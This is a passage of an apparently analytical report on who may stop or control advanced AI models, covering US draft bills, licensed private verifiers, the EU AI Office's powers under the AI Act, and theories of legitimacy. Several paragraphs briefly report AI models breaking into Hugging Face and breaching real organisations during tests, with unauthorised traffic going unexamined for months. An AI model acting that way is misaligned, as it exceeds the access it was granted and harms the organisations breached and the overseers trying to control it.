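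How much power the ban would delegate depends on how it defines the systems it covers. According to the sponsors' summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would cover systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Today's models already exceed most people at some mental tasks and fail at others. Whoever decides how many tasks a system must match people on, and which people to compare it with, would decide whether the ban covers products that a billion people use.

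| Bill | Who can stop a model | What must be shown | Role of judges | Discretion for officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Nobody directly | | Fines and injunctions for breaking the act | Broad on safety rules, none on shutdowns |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review final orders | Broad, with deadlines and reasons |
| Anthropic's bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk from three listed sources | Decide first | Narrow |
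| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A reported incident outside testing | Not specified in published summaries | Broad over a small set of systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a permanent ban | The system fits the definition | Would have to interpret the definition | Narrow on the policy, broad on what it covers |

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would keep even more of the decision with legislators. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval for a federal charter and would have to renew it every ten years. This would let voters hold legislators responsible for each approval, but it would also invite the kind of favours that Congress writes into tax law.

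### Private auditors as regulators

The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill all rely on private evaluators. The first two call them independent verification organisations and require Commerce to license them. A verifier would inspect a developer's records, staff and systems, judge whether its safeguards are adequate and report to the government. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write lasting safety rules. Licensed verifiers could compete to find better tests, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

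American finance has relied on a similar bargain since the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress let stock exchanges keep disciplining their own members and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise them. In 1938 it extended the system to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Their association later became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's part to a shotgun kept loaded behind the door. The industry, which knew its own tricks, would pay for most of the policing, and the SEC would step in when that policing failed.

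Self-regulation in the securities industry has failed several times. In 1938 Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, went to prison for stealing money, including some from a fund for the families of dead members. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers' association had neglected to police them and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. Each scandal strengthened public control, and since 1975 the SEC has had to approve most of the rules of self-regulatory bodies and can rewrite them.

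Brokers cannot choose a milder alternative to FINRA, but the bills let each AI developer choose its verifier, so company auditors are a better comparison. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. In 2002, Congress responded to the collapse of both firms by creating a public board to inspect auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer from making its compliance auditor's pay depend on the result. This bans the most direct way to buy a favorable audit, but as in Illinois, the auditor still has a reason to please the developer to keep its business.

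The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment on this system in 2013. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid a flat fee from a common pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke is far easier to measure than AI risk, so repeating measurements might work less well for AI. But assigning the verifier and pooling the fees would be simple, and the June draft already lets CAISI collect fees from large developers.

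Defenders of private verifiers reply that a public body still makes the final decision, which matters a great deal legally. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC could review the decision. AI verifiers would have much less power than FINRA, since they could only report, recommend and refer cases, so the arrangement would probably survive a court challenge.

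The public body's final say depends on its ability to check the assessments, and officials who cannot test a model themselves will struggle to tell a good assessment from a lenient one. Both House texts would also shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. The shield has a purpose, because one disaster could bankrupt any firm willing to do the work. But it removes the threat of lawsuits that company auditors face, which leaves losing the licence as the main sanction. Officials could also threaten a verifier's licence to get a harsher or kinder report on a particular company. As a partial remedy, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report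 every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the tactic by which a minority blocks a bill. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

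The midterm elections matter sooner for oversight than for legislation. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and which documents to request, and they can enforce a request with a subpoena, a legally binding order. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) predicts early inquiries into what the executive branch built on its own authority, including the voluntary review of new models. Until now, Democrats who asked Lutnick about CAISI's missing reports or the June letter could only complain when he did not answer. If they become chairs, they could subpoena the test results his department cited and the framework that companies were not allowed to copy.

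An administration can resist a congressional subpoena for a long time. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress, and civil suits are slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. Companies have less reason to resist. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI have their own copies of letters, emails and test reports, so a committee might learn more about the government's conduct from them than from the government.

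Spending bills give Congress more leverage because a veto by Trump would also leave agencies he cares about without funds. Legislators could pay for more testers at CAISI on condition that it publishes results, or forbid spending on lawsuits against state AI laws. The Senate can also delay or reject nominees to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Divided government may change the bills as well. In the past, Congress has given agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency, and Trahan's revisions partly fit that pattern. She would give Trump's Commerce Department more power to correct unsafe developers, but would let states go further if the department did nothing. Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Such a law would offer less to technology companies that had hoped for a single set of national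 rules, and without their support it would have more trouble winning the Republican votes it needs.

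## The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission the power to stop a dangerous AI model, while Congress is still debating who should have that power in the United States. The Commission is the EU's executive, and it both proposes laws and enforces them. The directly elected European Parliament passed the Act together with the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The Commission supervises AI models through its AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

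### Who holds which power

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm. They must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Parliament and the Council wrote these duties into the Act, so the Commission cannot drop them.

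Legislators also set an initial threshold for the second tier. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to belong there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but bears the burden of proof. Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as how many businesses use it. A designated company must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

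| Power | Article | Who holds it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the first threshold | 51(2) | Parliament and the Council | Providers can rebut the presumption |
| Changing the threshold | 51(3), 97 | Commission | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| Designating a model | 51(1), 52(4) | Commission | EU courts; reassessment after six months |
| Warning of a risk | 90 | Scientific panel | The Commission need not act on it |
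| Demanding documents and testing a model | 91, 92 | Commission | EU courts |
| Requiring safeguards or withdrawal | 93 | Commission | Hearing for the company; EU courts |
| Fining a provider | 101 | Commission | Hearing; EU courts can change the amount |

The most drastic power in Article 93 has the loosest wording. The Commission can require extra safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", with no mention of an evaluation. These instructions are called requests, although a company that ignores one can be fined. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commission would still have to give reasons, and Article 94 entitles the company to a hearing first, a right Anthropic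 did not have in June. The company would get at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent.

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission. It first met only around the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model only if at least half of its members plus one agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under Article 90, the Commission may then investigate after informing the European AI Board, a committee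 of national representatives, but it doesn't have to. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, so the Commission could ignore a warning without the public finding out.

Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain to the Commission about that company, and employees can report anonymously. Citizens have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). So the people best placed to alert the Commission are insiders and business customers, some of whom depend on the company they would be reporting.

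### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the Commission. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its staff work in the department for digital policy under Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for both policing Europe's technology industry and strengthening it.

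Voters influence the office only indirectly. Parliament elects the Commission's president, whom the national leaders propose, and approves the commissioners as a group. Its members can question Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office. The president can make a single commissioner resign, but Parliament can remove one against the president's wishes only by dismissing the whole Commission, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. A motion to do that in July 2025 won 175 votes, with 360 against. EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government.

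Moving the testers to an independent agency would take them out of Virkkunen's chain of command. The EU has dozens of agencies with their own directors and management boards, such as the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps supervise financial markets. But EU courts limit what an agency may decide, under case law that began with a dispute about scrap metal.

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap with levies on steelmakers. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The judges held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion, because another body would then be making policy for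 which the institution is supposed to answer.

The Court relaxed this Meroni doctrine in 2014. An EU law let ESMA temporarily ban short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Britain, then a member state, argued that the law gave ESMA the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbade. The Court upheld the power because legislators had limited it closely. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

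Under these two rulings, an EU agency could almost certainly test models and report which ones cross a threshold. It could perhaps suspend a model for a few months under conditions like ESMA's. A general power to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks would be much harder to defend, because that is a policy choice. In American law, *Trump v. Slaughter* limits agency independence for a different reason, which is to protect the president's control over officials.

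The EU's approach to medicines suggests a middle course. The European Medicines Agency publishes a scientific opinion on a drug, and the Commission makes the legal decision. If the Commission departs from the opinion, it must explain why in writing. An AI agency could publish opinions on models under the same rule. The Commission would still make the decision, but it could no longer overrule the people who tested a model without giving its reasons.

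### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which tests, or how much a company must do about the risks it finds. The Act provides for a Code of Practice to fill in these details. Parliament and the Council left the code to the Commission, which asked outside experts to write it. The experts consulted the companies that would have to follow it.

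The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. From September 2024 they led four working groups with nearly a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries. They published three drafts, in November, December and March, and took comments on each.

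The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that companies would have to assess. The third made it optional, leaving four compulsory subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Virkkunen that this weakened what they had agreed. The final text partly reversed this by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but the same four subjects are still the only ones they must always assess in full. It also requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

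The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that leading developers had meetings with the chairs that other participants did not. The complaint matters because the Code determines how strictly officials read Article 55. But the developers know which tests are feasible. The drafts and the final text were also public. By contrast, American companies had to memorise the framework for reviewing their models, and outsiders still cannot read it.

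The chairs finished the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56. Under the same article, the Commission could impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August, which gave companies a reason to cooperate. The Commission and the Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

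Signing the Code adds no duties under the Act and does not prove that a company has met its existing ones. A signatory can point to the Code to show compliance, while Article 55 requires other companies to show that they have adequate means of their own for complying. When the Commission sets a fine, it takes a company's commitments under the Code into account. It has also warned that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has the same obligations as OpenAI, which has, but must design its own way of proving that it meets them. These differences put some pressure on companies to sign.

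Until July 2026, the Commission and the Board assessed codes together, and the Commission could make a code valid throughout the EU if a committee of national officials agreed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the law so that the Commission assesses codes alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission lost the power to make a code valid throughout the EU, which it had never used on this Code, but it now has the final say on whether a code drafted under its own supervision is adequate.

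### Standards written by private bodies

The Code is meant to serve until Europe has harmonised standards, which are technical documents that carry more legal weight. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so officials must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. Their members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN, and volunteers whose employers can afford to send them do most of the drafting. The Commission asks for a standard, a joint committee on AI drafts it, and national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law, and the standard gains legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication helps the arrangement comply with *Meroni* because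 a public institution makes the decision with legal consequences.

In practice the Commission depends heavily on the people who draft the standards, because an official who rejects one has no replacement for months or years. Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. This is because industry has most of the engineers, but many of the AI standards concern bias and fundamental rights, on which engineers have no special authority. The courts have slowly come to treat standards more like law. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it can interpret them, and in 2024 that the public has a right to read some of them for free. The standards bodies had resisted free access because they earn money from selling standards.

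Private standards bodies can also help delay a law by missing deadlines, even though they have no authority over when it takes effect. CEN and CENELEC did not deliver the first AI standards by April 2025, as the Commission had asked. Most of these standards concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council cite the missing standards as one of their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

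### What Parliament, governments and courts can stop

The Commission can change some parts of the Act by delegated act, a regulation that adds to or amends the less essential parts of a law. It would use one to move the 10^25 threshold, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as under review. Article 97 requires it to consult experts from every member state first and then notify Parliament and the Council, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by three more. If the Commission notified them on 1 March that it was raising the threshold to 10^26, as in California, the change could not take effect before 1 June unless both said in advance that they had no objection. Either could delay it until 1 September. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make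 such changes.

In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, though neither can rewrite it. This makes it harder for the Commission to depart from the bargain that produced the AI Act. The bar is still high, because an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (at least 361 of 720) or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The US Congress has no equivalent power. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let one chamber cancel an agency's decision, so Congress now has to pass a new law that the president can veto.

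A veto is also no use when the Commission does nothing. Parliament and the Council told it to update the threshold "when necessary", but it may be slow to decide that an update is necessary. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a legal deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Article 51 sets no such deadline, so a similar case over the AI threshold would be harder to win.

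Parliament and the Council cannot veto the Commission's guidelines either. The Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, but the guidelines treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The guidelines do not bind judges, but a small developer will probably base its plans on them. Parliament and the Council also cannot veto decisions about a particular company, such as a designation, a recall or a fine.

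EU judges can review every decision the Commission makes under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions they usually look for clear errors and inadequate reasons, much as American judges do under the "arbitrary or capricious" test. A decision stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it.

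The main weakness of court review is that it is slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel more than €1 billion in 2009, and Intel finally won its case in 2024. A company can wait that long to get money back, but a model that the Commission had wrongly recalled would be obsolete within a year or two. A temporary court order suspending the recall would therefore matter far more to the company than the final ruling.

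People who think the Commission is too lenient have a harder time challenging it in court than companies that think it is too strict. Since a 1963 ruling, anyone challenging a decision addressed to someone else has generally had to show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A charity worried about biological weapons could rarely do that. American law also gives companies better means of fighting strictness than the public has of fighting leniency.

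### The first months of enforcement

On 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

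Each request from the AI Office must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline for answering. The White House gave OpenAI no such statement when officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

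The office is small for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The omnibus says the office must have adequate resources but leaves the normal budget process intact, so it guarantees no particular sum. Its preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Permanent staff are harder to push out than people on short contracts, so this would help the office's independence as well as its competence.

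Two incidents in July exposed a further weakness. The EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through Parliament. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed his complaint and his call for a more active AI Office. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, because a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but a company can argue that this duty does not cover a model it has not yet put on the European market. If that is right, the office may be among the last to hear about accidents in testing.

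The omnibus widened the office's role beyond models to many of the products built on them. The office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If a national authority asks it to act against one of these systems, it must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. It must publish its decisions against these systems, naming the company and any penalty. Article 101, on fines for model providers, requires only that the Commission inform the Board "as appropriate".

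### The omnibus and outside pressure

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because standards were missing and governments were unprepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their national contact point would be.

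In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay of its own, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. The Trump administration also put pressure on the EU. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, and in December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from the United States over his part in the EU's rules for online platforms. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

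Politicisation means using appointments, funding or case-by-case pressure to make an agency's findings or decisions serve those in office. A postponement that applies to every company, and that elected legislators passed in public, is ordinary politics, although the timing gives critics reason to suspect that the pressure worked. Legislators refused the Commission some of what it wanted. It had proposed that its own decision on whether the standards were ready should start the countdown to the rules taking effect, but Parliament and the Council fixed dates in the law instead. They kept a duty to register certain systems that the Commission had tried to drop, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. They also added to the Commission's text a ban on AI that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent.

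Legislators also kept the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models, although the companies most affected are American. Raposo (2026) criticises the omnibus from the other side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

Pressure on individual cases would be more worrying, and there is some evidence of it in other areas of EU law. In September 2025 news agencies reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a fine on Google's advertising business because he feared American tariffs. Commissioners take major decisions together, so a large AI fine could meet similar objections from colleagues with other interests to protect. But the Commission announced the €2.95 billion Google fine a few days after the reports, and in January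 2026 it opened an investigation into Musk's X over sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), even though Musk had been one of Trump's most prominent allies.

Under the AI Act itself, there is no public sign that the Commission has spared a company for political reasons. Outsiders would struggle to find one, because the Commission has not said which developers received its safety requests or how they answered. Before enforcement began, civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If the Commission named the recipients once each inquiry closed, members of Parliament could at least check whether American and European developers, and signatories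 and non-signatories, had faced the same questions.

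## What makes control over advanced AI legitimate

People can ask what gives the AI Office's officials the right to take a model off the market, even if the office treats every developer alike. They can ask the same of a commerce secretary who sends a private letter, or of a company that decides which banks may use its best model. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, even when they dislike it.

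### The right to decide and public acceptance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy." The sociologist Max Weber considered a government legitimate if the people living under it believed it was. Many philosophers instead mean a moral standard, which even a popular government can fail to meet. This standard is less demanding than justice. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate but unjust, so a citizen may think a fairly passed AI law is unwise and still have reason to obey it.

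If a government hid a model's dangerous test results and reassured the public, people might accept a decision they had no good reason to accept. An honest, lawful recall of a popular chatbot might be morally legitimate and still cause outrage.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense and argues that good performance does not win acceptance by itself. For example, social media gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri proposes that lawmakers place important AI rules in institutions that a country already treats as authoritative, explain them in terms its people recognise, and guarantee impartial review of contested decisions. These steps also help meet the moral standard, because people who can see and challenge the reasons for a decision are better able to tell whether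 it deserves acceptance.

### Votes, results, procedure and reasons

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) draws two tests of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy when they express what the people want, and output legitimacy when they solve problems that people cannot solve on their own, without abusing minorities or serving officials' private interests.

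A popular secret order is a hard case for input legitimacy. Suppose 70 per cent of Americans want to keep foreign spies away from powerful AI models, and the president secretly orders one company to cut off its foreign users. Voters support the aim, but because they cannot see the order, they cannot tell whether it serves that aim or punishes a company the president dislikes. The order also affects foreign users, who cannot vote in American elections. Scharpf saw the same mismatch in economics, where the German central bank's interest rates could put French workers out of work although French voters had never approved the policy. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to two models because of a decision by an American official.

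An effective but unelected regulator is a hard case for output legitimacy. *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, by Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, recounts Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies leave constitutional cases, interest rates and criminal prosecutions largely to unelected officials. Scharpf later decided that output should come first, because solving shared problems is the basic reason for having a government. But the public has to be able to see the results. If an AI regulator blocks ten models and no disaster follows, the public may not be able to tell whether the regulator prevented one or the models were harmless.

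The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third test, throughput legitimacy, for the process between the vote and the result. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open that process is. They argue that a bad process can discredit a popular or successful policy, but a good one cannot make up for bad results or for ignoring citizens.

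An agency could publish every draft and answer every comment, yet get 900 of its 1,000 comments from AI companies and groups they fund. The process would be transparent and open, but Schmidt and Wood warn that too many participants of one kind can do harm. Cohen and colleagues describe how large firms flood agencies with favourable comments and donate to nonprofits whose support then looks independent. More rounds of consultation may make this worse, because big firms can afford to attend them all. Campaigners made a similar complaint about developers' access to the people drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

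Openness at one stage can also hide exclusion at another. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anyone can contribute to the standard, but the foundation behind it limits the number of top-tier members and restricts who can sit on its governing board.

A fourth test is public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this test requires the rules of common life to be justifiable to everyone they bind, by reasons those people could reasonably accept. Suppose Congress banned superintelligence because most members believed that only God may create minds. The ban could be popular, and Congress could pass it openly, but it would fail this test because many citizens do not share the belief. A ban based on public safety could pass the test. A secret order might rest on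 an acceptable reason, but the people it binds cannot check whether it does.

Public reason rules out some arguments but doesn't settle many AI disputes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Other informed people think the risk is tiny. Both sides appeal to safety, a reason everyone accepts, but they want opposite policies.

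### When a catastrophe seems close

Officials sometimes argue that the danger is too great for ordinary accountability. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
2. Officials may discover the danger when only hours remain to prevent it.
3. Explaining or debating the decision would take too long, or would help an attacker.
4. An official acting alone would probably reduce the danger.
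5. The expected harm avoided is greater than the harm the order does, including any damage to democratic government.
6. So the official may act without having to answer for the decision.

The first three premises are sometimes true, but the fourth is less secure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a UN scientific panel's findings on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. An official deciding alone in May would have had little idea what to stop.

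The fifth premise depends on numbers that the official supplies. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and blocking the model costs $100 million. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. An official who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects to save $1 billion. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected saving is only $10 million, which is less than the order costs. If nobody else sees the evidence, nobody else can find the mistake, and the official may repeat it with the next model.

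The official who declares an emergency often gains power from it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI and lists abuse by the state among the system's risks. The proposed safeguards include oversight boards, limits on how officials may use the information, and sunset clauses. A sunset clause does little, though, if the official who benefits from the power can renew it alone.

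Repeated emergencies may also wear down public trust. In *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*, Scharpf reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, a period when creditor governments and unelected officials imposed harsh conditions on indebted countries. Job losses would have damaged trust anyway, so the figures cannot show how much the emergency decisions contributed. But a government that loses credibility by declaring a doubtful emergency will find it harder to get cooperation when a real one occurs.

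A moral objection remains even if the official's numbers are right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if people knew for certain what they ought to do, that knowledge could justify making others do it. Because they do not, those in power also need a political justification. Deciding whether to block a model involves this kind of uncertainty because the official must weigh a risk of mass death against definite losses to patients, businesses and researchers.

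Together, the premises support letting officials act before they explain, but not letting them withhold an explanation permanently, because the shortage of time ends within days and officials can show secrets to a judge or a committee in private. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast appeal and a record of decisions not to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary who issued an order would decide whether to renew it. Stock exchanges use another safeguard by setting in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, so nobody has to choose the threshold during a panic.

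### Companies that govern themselves

AI companies make similar decisions whenever they release or withhold a model, and the public did not choose their leaders. Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, two former federal officials, warn in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that the important decisions about AI are made by a handful of people who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies could build intelligence tools and cyberweapons for internal use without the checks that apply to a state.

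Most businesses can reasonably say that they don't need anyone's vote to choose their products or customers. That argument is weaker for an AI company when its choices endanger people who never deal with it, such as patients of a hospital that criminals attack using its model.

Directors normally answer to shareholders, but OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him, but pressure from employees and an investor reversed its decision. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. Both officials are elected, so their oversight is one of the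 few ways voters can influence, even indirectly, how an AI company governs itself.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it the power to eventually elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than investors to favour rapid development. The public has no part in choosing trustees or changing the arrangement. Trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

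**Shareholders.** Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so more people can now vote on its affairs, but each vote costs money. Shareholders gain when the company grows and bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Public shareholders may also lack control, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

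**Outside evaluators.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with bank supervision, Amodei's own model. Banks do not choose their supervisors or control their pay, and the supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. An evaluator with employee-level access can find a problem, but if the company ignores it, the evaluator can only complain or publish. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy they recommend, but the comparison with banks does not depend on that remedy.

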